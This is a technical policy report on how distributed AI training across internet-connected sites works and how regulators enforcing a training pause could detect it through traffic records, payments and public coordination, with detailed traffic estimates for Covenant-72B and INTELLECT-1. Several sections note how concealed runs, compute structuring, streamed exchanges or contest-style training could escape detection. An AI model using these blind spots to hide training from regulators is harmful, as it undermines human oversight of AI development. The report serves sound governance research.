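# Detecting wide-area distributed AI training through network traffic, payments and public coordination

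## What wide-area distributed training is, and why a pause would have to find it

Wide-area distributed training means training one AI model on machines at separate sites that communicate over the internet. Developers have traditionally trained large models inside a single data centre, because the chips have to exchange data faster than an ordinary internet connection can carry it. With methods published since 2023, the chips exchange far less data, and start-ups and volunteer networks have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters on hardware around the world.

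Wide-area distributed training matters for AI regulation because many proposals for limiting development rely on someone being able to find the data centre. This is usually easy because large training runs use so much power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan noted in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Some researchers want governments to be able to impose a pause regime, meaning an agreement or law that temporarily forbids or limits large AI training, together with the bodies that enforce it. Such a regime could monitor every large site and still miss a run that doesn't use one. An outsider looking for that run would have to rely on indirect traces: traffic between the machines, payments to the people who own them, public calls for participants, and the model files that the organisers publish.

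### How separate machines train one model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a program uses to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the parameters. Chips process a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions, and compute for every parameter the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. This set of directions is the gradient. The chips then change the parameters in those directions and move on to the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of updates. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers. A common rule of thumb is that this total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

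To finish training sooner, developers give each of several groups of machines a full copy of the model and divide every batch of text among the groups. Each group computes a gradient from its share. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. If they skipped the exchange, each copy would learn only from its own share of the text, and the copies would diverge into several weaker models.

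A gradient contains a number for every parameter, so a large model's gradients are slow to send over a home internet connection. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates the time needed for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days. The whole run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

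DiLoCo, a family of methods that began with a 2023 paper by Arthur Douillard and colleagues, gets round this by making exchanges rare. Each node (the hardware at one site in the run) starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for many steps, ending with slightly different parameters, θᵢ. The change, θᵢ − θ, is the node's pseudo-gradient. The nodes send each other their pseudo-gradients, use the average to update θ, and start again from the new value. One cycle of local training and exchange is called a synchronisation round. Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 500. Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 this way, the nodes trained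 alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising.

Epoch AI reports that spreading training from one node to eight lowers the model's quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times the FLOP of a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

DiLoCo also requires each node to hold the entire model, which rules out small machines, so some groups split the model. Each node holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. The company Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics processors (GPUs). Slow links matter even less for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through scored attempts at problems. Most of the machines only have to generate attempts, and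 can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes this way.

### A company, a community, a concealed operation

Kryś and colleagues argue for separate terms for two kinds of wide-area training that policy writing often treats as one. In "distributed" training a central body coordinates several distant pools of hardware, while in "decentralised" training a community contributes the hardware and no central body is in charge. Both rely on the same technical advances, but they pose quite different problems for an enforcer.

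In the company case, a large developer links its own data centres, usually because no single location can supply enough electricity. OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several sites. Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) that by November 2026 power and cooling limits were pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models an extreme version, with 23 sites beside gas power plants in the eastern United States, 4,800 km of fibre between them and a total draw of 10 gigawatts. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. These sites would exchange full gradients every few seconds over private cables, so their traffic would not cross the internet. This report still covers the case because an enforcer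 would again have to add up what several sites are doing.

It is also the easiest case to watch. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, however they spread it out. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites with fibre would require large construction projects. This seems right as long as frontier training needs large sites and fast links, but Heim and Pilz warn that a shift towards reinforcement learning could weaken both requirements.

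Community runs pool hardware from independent owners. Some are permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval. The best-known example is Covenant-72B, which a project called Templar completed in March 2026. Its organisers emphasised in Templar Research's *checkpoint one* that two earlier runs they used for comparison had admitted only approved participants. Community runs are hard to hide because strangers have to be able to find them, but they may also be hard to stop. In a true peer-to-peer network, the nodes coordinate among themselves, and if some drop out, the rest reorganise and carry on. Kryś and colleagues point out that such a network would have no obvious point of accountability or intervention. They add that no training project had reached full decentralisation by mid-2025, so in practice there was still someone to contact about a run.

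In the concealed case, the operator of a training run wants to escape oversight. Kryś and colleagues discuss this as compute structuring, which means splitting a run among providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They think that monitoring data volumes and network addresses might reveal it, but that this will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A concealed operation would have a single organiser, as a company does, and small scattered sites, as a community does, so an inspector would have no conspicuous building to look for and no open project to join.

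### What a pause would need to see

A pause regime's design determines how much of this it has to detect. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sketched a design that needs relatively little detection. He would prefer to rely on legal liability for harm, and offers a "soft pause" in case that proves too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if three international bodies all sign off each week. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so that no government could quietly exempt its own military. The scheme excludes consumer hardware because he does not want kill switches in people's laptops.

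A soft pause would stop industrial hardware whatever it was doing, so nobody would have to work out which machines were training. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures different hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip. On that base, the 1–10% left running would be roughly 160,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, while the largest single data centres then had about 300,000. The remainder could therefore be substantial, and people could combine any small sites in it only over a network. Buterin can tolerate some of this, since his goal is to gain time. He also expects the time to be limited, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

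The agreement proposed in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require far more of its inspectors. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The upper limit on training is strict by current standards, since the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

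These thresholds apply to a whole run, but an inspector visits one site at a time. A lone cluster of 16 H100s would take years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it can reasonably be left alone, but a set of such clusters training the same model could get there much sooner. To apply the rule, the coalition would have to establish that the machines at several sites are training a model rather than running a finished one for users, that they are all training the same model, and roughly how much computation has gone into it so far. To halt the run, it would also need to find the coordinator, or enough of the nodes that the rest could not continue.

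### How large the public runs are

The public record is fairly reassuring for now, because the largest known runs fall below the agreement's ban. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^22 FLOP. TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8×10^23 FLOP by the six-times rule. The agreement would have required approval and monitoring for both runs but would have banned neither. Covenant-72B may not be the largest decentralized run, because Epoch AI's list from December 2025 already extends to 6×10^23 FLOP, which is also below the ban.

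The coalition would probably also have noticed Covenant-72B through its hardware. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes about 20 participants, each running eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, eight B200s are roughly 18 H100-equivalents, slightly too many to keep outside a monitored facility. Clark compares the finished model to models people were happy to use in 2023 or 2024.

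Developers have since trained larger models, but apparently not with more computation. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model across five US data centres in 2026, stopping after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used only about 7×10^20 FLOP, too little even to need monitoring. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* mentions a 176-billion-parameter demonstration on four nodes but not how much computation it used. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much bigger run on the network that had produced Covenant-72B, but there is no clear sign that anyone completed it. The same network has since released a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*.

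Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier runs. But their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around 2031.

Epoch doubts that the trend can last that long, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough hardware. Bandwidth is a lesser concern, though people disagree about it. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training, whereas Epoch's December article finds that existing methods could be pushed a good deal further. Templar's network, the largest active one Epoch found, had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins,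 was at its peak less than three times as powerful as Templar's network. Bitcoin's infrastructure, worth about $30 billion, suggests a much higher ceiling, but Bitcoin pays its participants very well. Epoch infers from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The companies that could afford more hardware have little reason to train over the internet, since their own data centres are more efficient.

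Growth may already have slowed. At 20 times a year, the largest public run should have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but no public run of that size has appeared.

A pause would have to catch distributed training runs well behind the frontier, because the proposed ban begins at a fixed 10^24 FLOP, only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak throughput could perform 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the limit, while remaining well behind the leading companies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds by simulation that training above the proposed thresholds is feasible on sites small enough to escape registration.

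## What a training run sends over the internet

The training method determines a distributed run's traffic, so anyone who knows the method can estimate the traffic in advance. Covenant-72B is a good example because its developers published nearly all the numbers needed for the estimate.

### The traffic formula

In a DiLoCo-type run, each node trains alone for a while and then sends out its pseudo-gradient. The size of that message is

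bits sent per round = P × s × b

P is the number of parameters in the model. The pseudo-gradient has one value for each of them, and s is the share of those values that the node actually sends. The last term, b, is the number of bits the node spends on each value it sends, including any bits that tell the receiver which parameter the value belongs to. Dividing by the length of the round gives the average speed:

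average upload rate = (P × s × b) / T

Here T is the length of the whole synchronisation round in seconds, computing and exchange together.

How much a node downloads depends on how the nodes combine their updates. If each of N nodes fetches every other node's message, it downloads N − 1 messages per round, so its downloads grow with the size of the network. In a "ring all-reduce", each node instead passes partial sums to its neighbour until every node has the total. Each node sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of one message, which is less than twice the message size for any number of nodes.

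In *Distributed AI fabrics*, Camilli checked this kind of arithmetic by recording the packets that two and then four nodes exchanged while training a small language model. Traffic was directly proportional to the number of bits per parameter, and communication overhead grew with the number of nodes. All the nodes ran on one server that imitated separate sites, so the test supports the arithmetic but can't show how such traffic behaves on the open internet.

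The formula has no term for computing power. Faster chips affect the traffic only if they shorten the round. In Covenant-72B, the organisers fixed the computing time at 20 minutes for everyone, so a participant with twice the usual hardware would have sent as much data as the others.

### Covenant-72B in numbers

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters. At 32 bits per value, a complete pseudo-gradient would take up 291 GB. The nodes sent far less by using SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo introduced in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-Training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025). Each node divides the values into blocks of 4,096, picks the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to 2 bits each. It adds a 12-bit index to each value so the receiver knows its position in the block. The node keeps whatever it hasn't sent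 and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes to a parameter in a consistent direction build up until the node sends them.

Putting these settings into the formula gives

72.7 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 billion bits ≈ 2 GB

The message is about 146 times smaller than the complete pseudo-gradient, which matches the compression ratio that Lidin and colleagues report. The figure for the message size therefore seems fairly reliable.

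Each round lasted an average of 1,270 seconds: 20 minutes of computing, enough for 30 training steps, and a 70-second exchange. Uploading 2 GB per round works out to an average of about 12.5 megabits per second (Mb/s). Up to 20 nodes contributed to each round, so a node that fetched the other 19 updates would have downloaded about 38 GB, at an average of 238 Mb/s.

Each participant uploaded its pseudo-gradient to its own storage area at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and posted the location and a read key on a blockchain so that the others could find the file. A program called a validator scored the submissions and chose which ones to use, and every node then downloaded the chosen files. The nodes did not connect to each other for this exchange, so a participant's internet provider would have seen large transfers to and from Cloudflare and no connections to the 19 other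 nodes. Cloudflare could have seen the whole exchange, which by the formula came to as much as 40 GB in and 760 GB out per round.

The published timings do not fit these volumes. Lidin and colleagues give the 70-second average for nodes that never exceed 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 145 seconds and downloading 38 GB takes ten minutes. In 70 seconds, a node could upload at most 0.96 GB and download at most 4.4 GB.

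| Per node | From the formula | From the stated time and speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Upload per round | 2.0 GB | at most 0.96 GB |
| Download per round | 38 GB | at most 4.4 GB |
| Average upload rate | 12.5 Mb/s | 6 Mb/s |
| Average download rate | 238 Mb/s | 28 Mb/s |
| Upload per 30 days | 4.1 TB | 2.0 TB |
| Download per 30 days | 77 TB | 8.9 TB |

Neither paper explains the gap. Sarfi and colleagues report that they measured the timing in a test, and that the two speeds are the highest that one test node reached. The node's average speed must have been lower, which makes the gap slightly wider. They also describe a more compact way of coding the positions, but Covenant-72B used the plain 12-bit index, and even the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits would only reduce the upload to 1.3 GB.

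An earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 nodes has the same problem. If it used the same compression, each node had to upload 0.22 GB and download 3.1 GB, but only 0.17 GB and 0.75 GB could be transferred in the reported 12 seconds. The timings may leave out part of the transfer, for example because nodes download some files while computing, but this is a guess. For now, the estimate is roughly 2 to 4 TB uploaded and 9 to 77 TB downloaded per month. For uploads, 4 TB is probably the better figure because it follows directly from the published settings. The download figure is much less certain.

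Even if the formula is right, 38 GB is the maximum download. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, so a typical download would be about 32 GB. But an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round, and those whose updates the validator rejected had uploaded as much as the rest.

A node's other downloads add little to the total. It processed about 12 million tokens of training text per round, or about 47 MB at four bytes per token. A new node must also download the current model, which is about 145 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but it only has to repeat this if it falls out of sync with the others.

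### Ordinary speeds, unusual volumes

A connection that carries a steady 1 Mb/s moves about 0.32 TB in a month, so a node that sends and receives at a steady 40 Mb/s moves about 13 TB each way. Typical home connections can upload at around 60 Mb/s, so this speed is ordinary, but the monthly volume is very unusual for a home. An average American household with fixed broadband uses somewhat less than 1 TB a month, nearly all of it downloads, which is an average of under 3 Mb/s. People use their connections in short bursts, whereas a training node exchanges data day and night.

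Uploads should stand out more than downloads, because households upload little. By either estimate, a Covenant-72B node uploaded more in a month than an average household uploads and downloads combined.

These monthly figures assume that the rounds ran without breaks, which they probably didn't. The finished model had gone through about 6,190 rounds, which would have taken 91 days at 21 minutes each, but the run lasted from 12 September 2025 until March 2026. Average traffic over that period may have been only about half of what the table shows.

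Covenant-72B also probably had few nodes in people's homes. Each participant used eight B200 chips, and each chip can draw about a kilowatt by Nvidia's specifications. Servers like that usually sit in data centres, where tens of terabytes of traffic a month would be normal. The comparison with households matters more for designs that can use consumer hardware.

### How other designs change the pattern

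INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model than Covenant-72B, but its training run sent more data. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) explains that nodes sent every value of the pseudo-gradient at 8 bits each, which makes a 10 GB message for 10 billion parameters. The nodes combined their updates in a ring, so each sent and received about 18.6 GB per round when 14 nodes took part, the most at any one time.

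After each 38 minutes of computing, the exchange took between 1 and 7 minutes, depending on the configuration. Lidin and colleagues cite a higher average of 8.3 minutes for the 14-node network. These timings are plausible. Moving 18.6 GB in 8.3 minutes takes about 300 Mb/s, and the links between nodes could carry between 500 Mb/s and 4 Gb/s. Averaged over the whole round, the traffic is about 54 Mb/s, or 17 TB a month, in each direction.

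An INTELLECT-1 node would therefore have alternated between more than half an hour of almost no traffic and several minutes of heavy traffic in both directions. Every two seconds it sent a short signal to show that it was still running, and the system dropped it from the group after six seconds without one. A background program also kept measuring link speeds so that the nodes could arrange the ring to avoid the slowest links. When a new node joined, which happened every few days, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current state of the model from one of them.

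**Spreading out the exchange.** Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the burst. The nodes divide the parameters into groups and exchange one group at a time while training continues. Developers want this because it keeps their chips from standing idle during a long exchange. Sarfi and colleagues combined Streaming DiLoCo with SparseLoCo on a model with about 1 billion parameters, split into three groups. The largest single exchange fell from 35 MB to 11.7 MB, but the total volume did not change. The finished model was just as good. If INTELLECT-1 had spread its 18.6 GB evenly over the 38 minutes of computing, an observer would have seen a constant 65 Mb/s instead of a burst at 300 Mb/s.

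Operators can choose how often the nodes exchange data, but reducing the total volume is harder. In other experiments, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes, varying the number of steps between exchanges and the share of values sent. With 15 steps between exchanges, the best model came from sending about 3% of the values. With 100 steps, it came from sending 25%, so the volume per training step hardly changed, and the model was still somewhat worse. With 32 nodes, the longer interval cut the volume per step by about 40%, but the loss of quality was larger than with eight nodes. Rounding each value to 2 bits worked as well as using 32, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the training. These are small models, and better methods may well appear, but for now an operator who wants to send much less data has to accept a worse model.

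**Splitting the model.** When each node holds only some of the layers, the formula no longer describes most of the traffic. For every token, a node passes on its intermediate results and gets a correction of the same size back. The intermediate result for one token contains as many numbers as the model is wide. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, which at 16 bits per number makes 16 KB per token. Each of its nodes processed nearly 10,000 tokens a second. If one node had been split between two sites, the link between them would have carried about 1.3 gigabits per second in each direction throughout computation.

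Few home connections could manage that, so developers compress the intermediate results. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has shrunk them by a factor of up to 100. In the Covenant-72B example, this would leave about 13 Mb/s, close to the average upload of an actual Covenant-72B node. Larger models also need less communication per unit of computation when split this way, because doubling a model's width doubles the intermediate results but quadruples the computation.

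*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Participants with powerful hardware each hold a full copy of the model, while those with weaker hardware form groups that each share a copy. A run like this would produce a steady flow of traffic inside each group and occasional exchanges of pseudo-gradients between the copies.

**Reinforcement learning.** Machines that generate answers for training receive far more data than they send. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a central group of machines updated a 32-billion-parameter model while "inference workers" elsewhere used it to attempt mathematics and programming problems. After each update the workers needed the new version, a file of about 62 GB, which took 14 minutes on average to send at roughly 590 Mb/s. A worker that downloaded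 one new version every hour would receive 45 TB a month.

The workers send back very little by comparison. Most of it is text, at about 40 KB for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. They also return short proofs that they used the right version of the model, and they regularly contact the coordinating servers to report that they are running and to ask which step needs more attempts. The small size of this upload is a poor indicator of how much work a node is doing. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2's workers used about four times as much computing power as the machines that trained the model.

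The INTELLECT-2 workers never contacted each other. They downloaded the model in pieces from a handful of relay servers, much as people download films or software. The developers considered having workers share the file with each other, but decided against it because this would have revealed each worker's address to the others. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* uses the same star-shaped network for a different reason. Its workers are consumer Macs on home connections, which usually can't accept incoming connections from strangers, so each Mac has to start the connection to the centre. This design is the most likely to put nodes in ordinary homes, where their downloads would stand out but their uploads hardly would.

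### A training contest without synchronisation

All these designs need regular contact between the nodes, or between the nodes and a centre. Teutonic-I, a 10-billion-parameter model that appeared on Covenant-72B's old network in 2026, came from a contest that needed almost no such contact. The contest ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August. Participants, called miners, downloaded the best model so far (the "king"), tried to improve it on their own hardware, and submitted the result as a challenger. The organisers did not prescribe hardware, training data or training time.

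An evaluation program then tested the king and the challenger on the same passages of text and measured how well each predicted the next token. To win, the challenger had to beat the king by a set margin, and the difference had to be very unlikely to be due to luck. A challenger that won became the new king, and everyone else could start from it. Dendrite Holdings counts 2,163 of these duels and 203 wins for the challenger.

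The released model has 8.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so a submission was a file of about 17 GB. Even a miner who downloaded every new king would have fetched only three files a day on average, or about 50 GB. Hours or days of training could pass between the download and the upload with no traffic. Anyone who downloads an open model, adapts it and publishes the result would produce the same pattern, and many people do that for ordinary reasons.

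The contest wasted the work of losing challengers, and challengers lost about nine duels in ten. DiLoCo, by contrast, averages everyone's work. Each improvement also had to fit on a single miner's hardware. The method still produced a good model. Teutonic-I averaged 62.3% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters.

This complicates any rule that counts FLOP. The released version was the 191st king, so its training consisted of up to 191 successive pieces of work by miners who may never have exchanged a message. Each piece could be far below any threshold. To find the total, an enforcer would have to trace every winner in the sequence and work out how much computation each had used, and the traffic would be almost no help.

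## Recognising training in traffic records

Internet companies keep records of the traffic they carry, mostly for billing, capacity planning and defence against attacks. Anyone trying to find a distributed training run by its traffic would have to start from these records, because encryption hides almost all of the content. The usual type is the flow record, which summarises one connection by listing the addresses and ports at each end, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets.

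### Who can see the traffic

The internet provider has the most complete view of a single site. Everything the site sends or receives crosses the provider's equipment, and the provider knows the customer's name and street address. It can find heavy users without flow records, because a counter on the line gives the total volume. But it can't see the other sites in the training run unless they are also its customers.

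Backbone operators, which carry traffic between networks, can observe sites in many places. However, they see addresses rather than customers, and some internet providers put many households behind one shared address. They may also miss traffic to large content companies, which tend to connect directly to internet providers. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, so much of that traffic may never have crossed a backbone operator's network.

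A storage or relay host has the best view of any run that depends on it, as Cloudflare had of Covenant-72B. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) points out that a run's traffic is concentrated at the machines that combine results or coordinate the others. The paper discusses this as a congestion problem, but it also makes those machines a convenient place to observe a run. Some designs have no such place. In INTELLECT-1, for example, the nodes passed their updates directly to each other.

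A cloud company that rents out chips knows which hardware a customer has ordered, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but it usually can't read that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would log a data centre's traffic for later audits. The device would sit behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, because packets are unreadable before that point. Installing it there requires the operator's cooperation, so this is possible only at sites the enforcer already knows about.

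### What sampling and encryption leave behind

Many busy routers record only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000, and multiply up to estimate the total. This matters little for large transfers. A 2 GB upload consists of about 1.4 million packets, so the router would record about 1,400 of them, enough to estimate the volume to within about 3%. But most small messages go unrecorded. An INTELLECT-1 node sent a signal every two seconds, and a router sampling at this rate would record about two of these signals an hour.

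Traffic records preserve the volume of traffic better than its timing. Routers typically write a record for a long connection every few minutes, or every half hour, and the record doesn't show when within that period the bytes moved. Inside a data centre, this would hide the bursts that training produces. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, trained an image-recognition network on a test bench and found that traffic peaked at more than 60 times its average, even when measured over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, took a reading every 15 seconds, and on their graphs the bursts of a conventional training run merge into a flat line at around 2 GB per second.

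Wide-area training is much slower, which makes it easier to detect in traffic records. Covenant-72B exchanged data for 70 seconds in each 21-minute round, a pattern that one-minute records would show clearly. Half-hourly records would obscure it unless each transfer used a new connection with its own start and end times.

Encryption doesn't hide the addresses, sizes, directions and times of packets, and software can infer a good deal from those. *Taming Volatility* (2025) reports an F1 score of 95.2% for a program that classifies traffic in QUIC, a widely used encrypted protocol. The F1 score combines the share of a program's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Researchers have also identified websites, phone apps and household devices from encrypted traffic. Software can learn to recognise all of these from many known examples, which don't yet exist for wide-area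 training.

### How a detector could work

The easiest step is to discard nearly all lines. A detector would add up each line's traffic over several weeks and keep the lines that exchange large volumes, day and night, with the same few addresses. It should look at total traffic as well as long connections, because a node may open a new connection in every round. A cut-off of 1 TB uploaded per month would keep a Covenant-72B node, which uploaded 2 to 4 TB, and drop most households. It would also drop machines that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which upload little, and probably most miners in the Teutonic contest.

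For the lines that remain, the detector checks whether the traffic repeats. It divides time into intervals of, say, one minute and counts the bytes in each, xₜ. The autocorrelation at a lag of k minutes is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average. The result is close to 1 if busy minutes reliably follow other busy minutes k minutes later, and close to 0 if there is no such connection. A Covenant-72B node should produce peaks at about 21, 42 and 63 minutes. Over a full day, purely random traffic would typically give values within about 0.03 of zero, so even a weak rhythm should stand out.

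Real traffic is not random, though, because people use the internet more in the evening than at dawn. The detector would have to subtract this daily pattern first. Rounds also vary in length, which blurs the peaks. If the nodes spread their exchange evenly over the round, as in Streaming DiLoCo, there may be no rhythm to detect.

The next step is to compare sites. Nodes in a synchronised run have to exchange updates at about the same time, so their bursts should coincide in every round. One coincidence means little, because two unrelated lines with a burst every 21 minutes will start within a minute of each other about a tenth of the time. But if their periods differ by just 1%, they will be half a round apart within 50 rounds, or less than a day. Two lines whose bursts coincide for a week almost certainly share a schedule. Comparing every pair among 100 million lines would take 5 × 10¹⁵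 comparisons, so the volume test has to come first. If it leaves 100,000 lines, the number falls to 5 billion, which is manageable. The providers would still have to pool their records, if the law allows it, and keep their clocks accurate.

Finally, the detector groups the sites into runs. If nodes connect directly, it can put any two that exchange large volumes of data into the same group, and the groups grow until they contain the whole network. This wouldn't have worked for Covenant-72B, because its nodes all connected to Cloudflare, as do millions of unrelated customers. The detector would have had to group the sites by timing alone or get Cloudflare's logs.

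Several ordinary services would pass some of these tests. The table gives a rough idea of which ones, based on how the services work. Finding the actual error rates would require measurements.

| Service | Large volume | Repeating period | Many sites at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Yes, mostly uploads | Often hourly or daily | Often, when they start on the hour |
| Video streaming | Yes, mostly downloads | Only over seconds | During popular broadcasts |
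| Security cameras | Yes, uploads | Rarely | Rarely |
| Content distribution | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, when servers fetch the same new file |
| File sharing | Yes, both directions | Rarely | Sometimes, within a group |

Backups and content distribution look the hardest to distinguish from training, because they can pass all three tests. Timing and size could still separate them. Backups usually start at set times, whereas Covenant-72B's rounds drifted through the hour. A backup's size also depends on how many files have changed, while a Covenant-72B node sent almost exactly the same amount every time. These differences are plausible, but they come from a single training run, and a different design could lack them.

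### Tests inside data centres

The closest thing to a working detector is a system for finding faults in training jobs. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform whose customers rent thousands of chips for training and don't disclose how they use them. When a job slows down, the platform's engineers have little information except network records, which list each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches it passed through.

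The program first treats every chip as its own group and merges two groups whenever it finds a flow between them. It then uses the known layout of the cluster to join groups that occupy the same servers. From one minute of records, it sorted 2,880 chips into 19 training jobs, and the engineers confirmed the result with the customers. It identifies individual training steps from the gaps between flows, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. In a test with 1,024 chips, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the job's logs.

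This shows that flow records without any content can reveal the structure of a training run in great detail, but not that they can reveal whether something is a training run. The grouping step would merge any machines that communicate, including a set of database servers. It works here because the chips on this platform are there for training, so Jiang and colleagues had no need to measure how often the program misclassifies other workloads as training. They also had complete records and a map of the network, and all the equipment had a single owner.

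Incomplete records make traffic hard to attribute even inside a data centre. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language-model development, could not attribute the traffic totals from its switches to individual jobs, because several jobs shared the same switches. An internet provider that records only a total for each line has the same difficulty, since a training node may share a line with everything else in the building.

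Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared training with inference (using a finished model to answer requests) on the same chips, using two rented servers with two A100s each. Conventional training of a model with 8 billion parameters sent more than 10 TB between the servers. With DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges, this fell to about 100 GB, and the constant stream became occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second with no traffic between them. The spikes were still easy to spot because inference with a language model averaged only around 10 KB per second. Image generation peaked at 700 KB per second, closer to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, and loading a model at the start briefly exceeded that limit.

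DiLoCo therefore still stands out from inference, but on the open internet a detector would also have to distinguish it from all other traffic. The prototype also raises an alarm when more than 2 GB passes between servers in an hour, a threshold that an hour of high-definition video, at about 3 GB, would exceed.

### Tests on encrypted federated learning

Federated learning is closely related to DiLoCo. Devices such as phones or hospital computers train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them and returns a new version. Some researchers have studied the encrypted traffic from federated learning because they worry that an eavesdropper could learn what kind of model the devices are training.

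Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, tried to distinguish convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. They simulated the server and its clients on one PC and recorded the size, direction and timing of the packets, in some cases while someone browsed the web. They trained three classifiers on 16 recordings. The best labelled all 23 test recordings correctly, and the other two made one mistake each. The test was so small that a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time would still get all 23 right about once in 20 attempts. Shuvo and Hossain think the best classifier probably learned peculiarities of their recordings.

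The follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), was more realistic. It used a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook, all connected by Wi-Fi, and recorded the traffic at the access point. F1 scores were at least 98% for model types that the classifier had seen before. With unfamiliar model types (the "open world" setting), the combined classifier scored 91% for convolutional networks and 88% for recurrent ones. About 15% of the traffic it labelled as convolutional came from something else.

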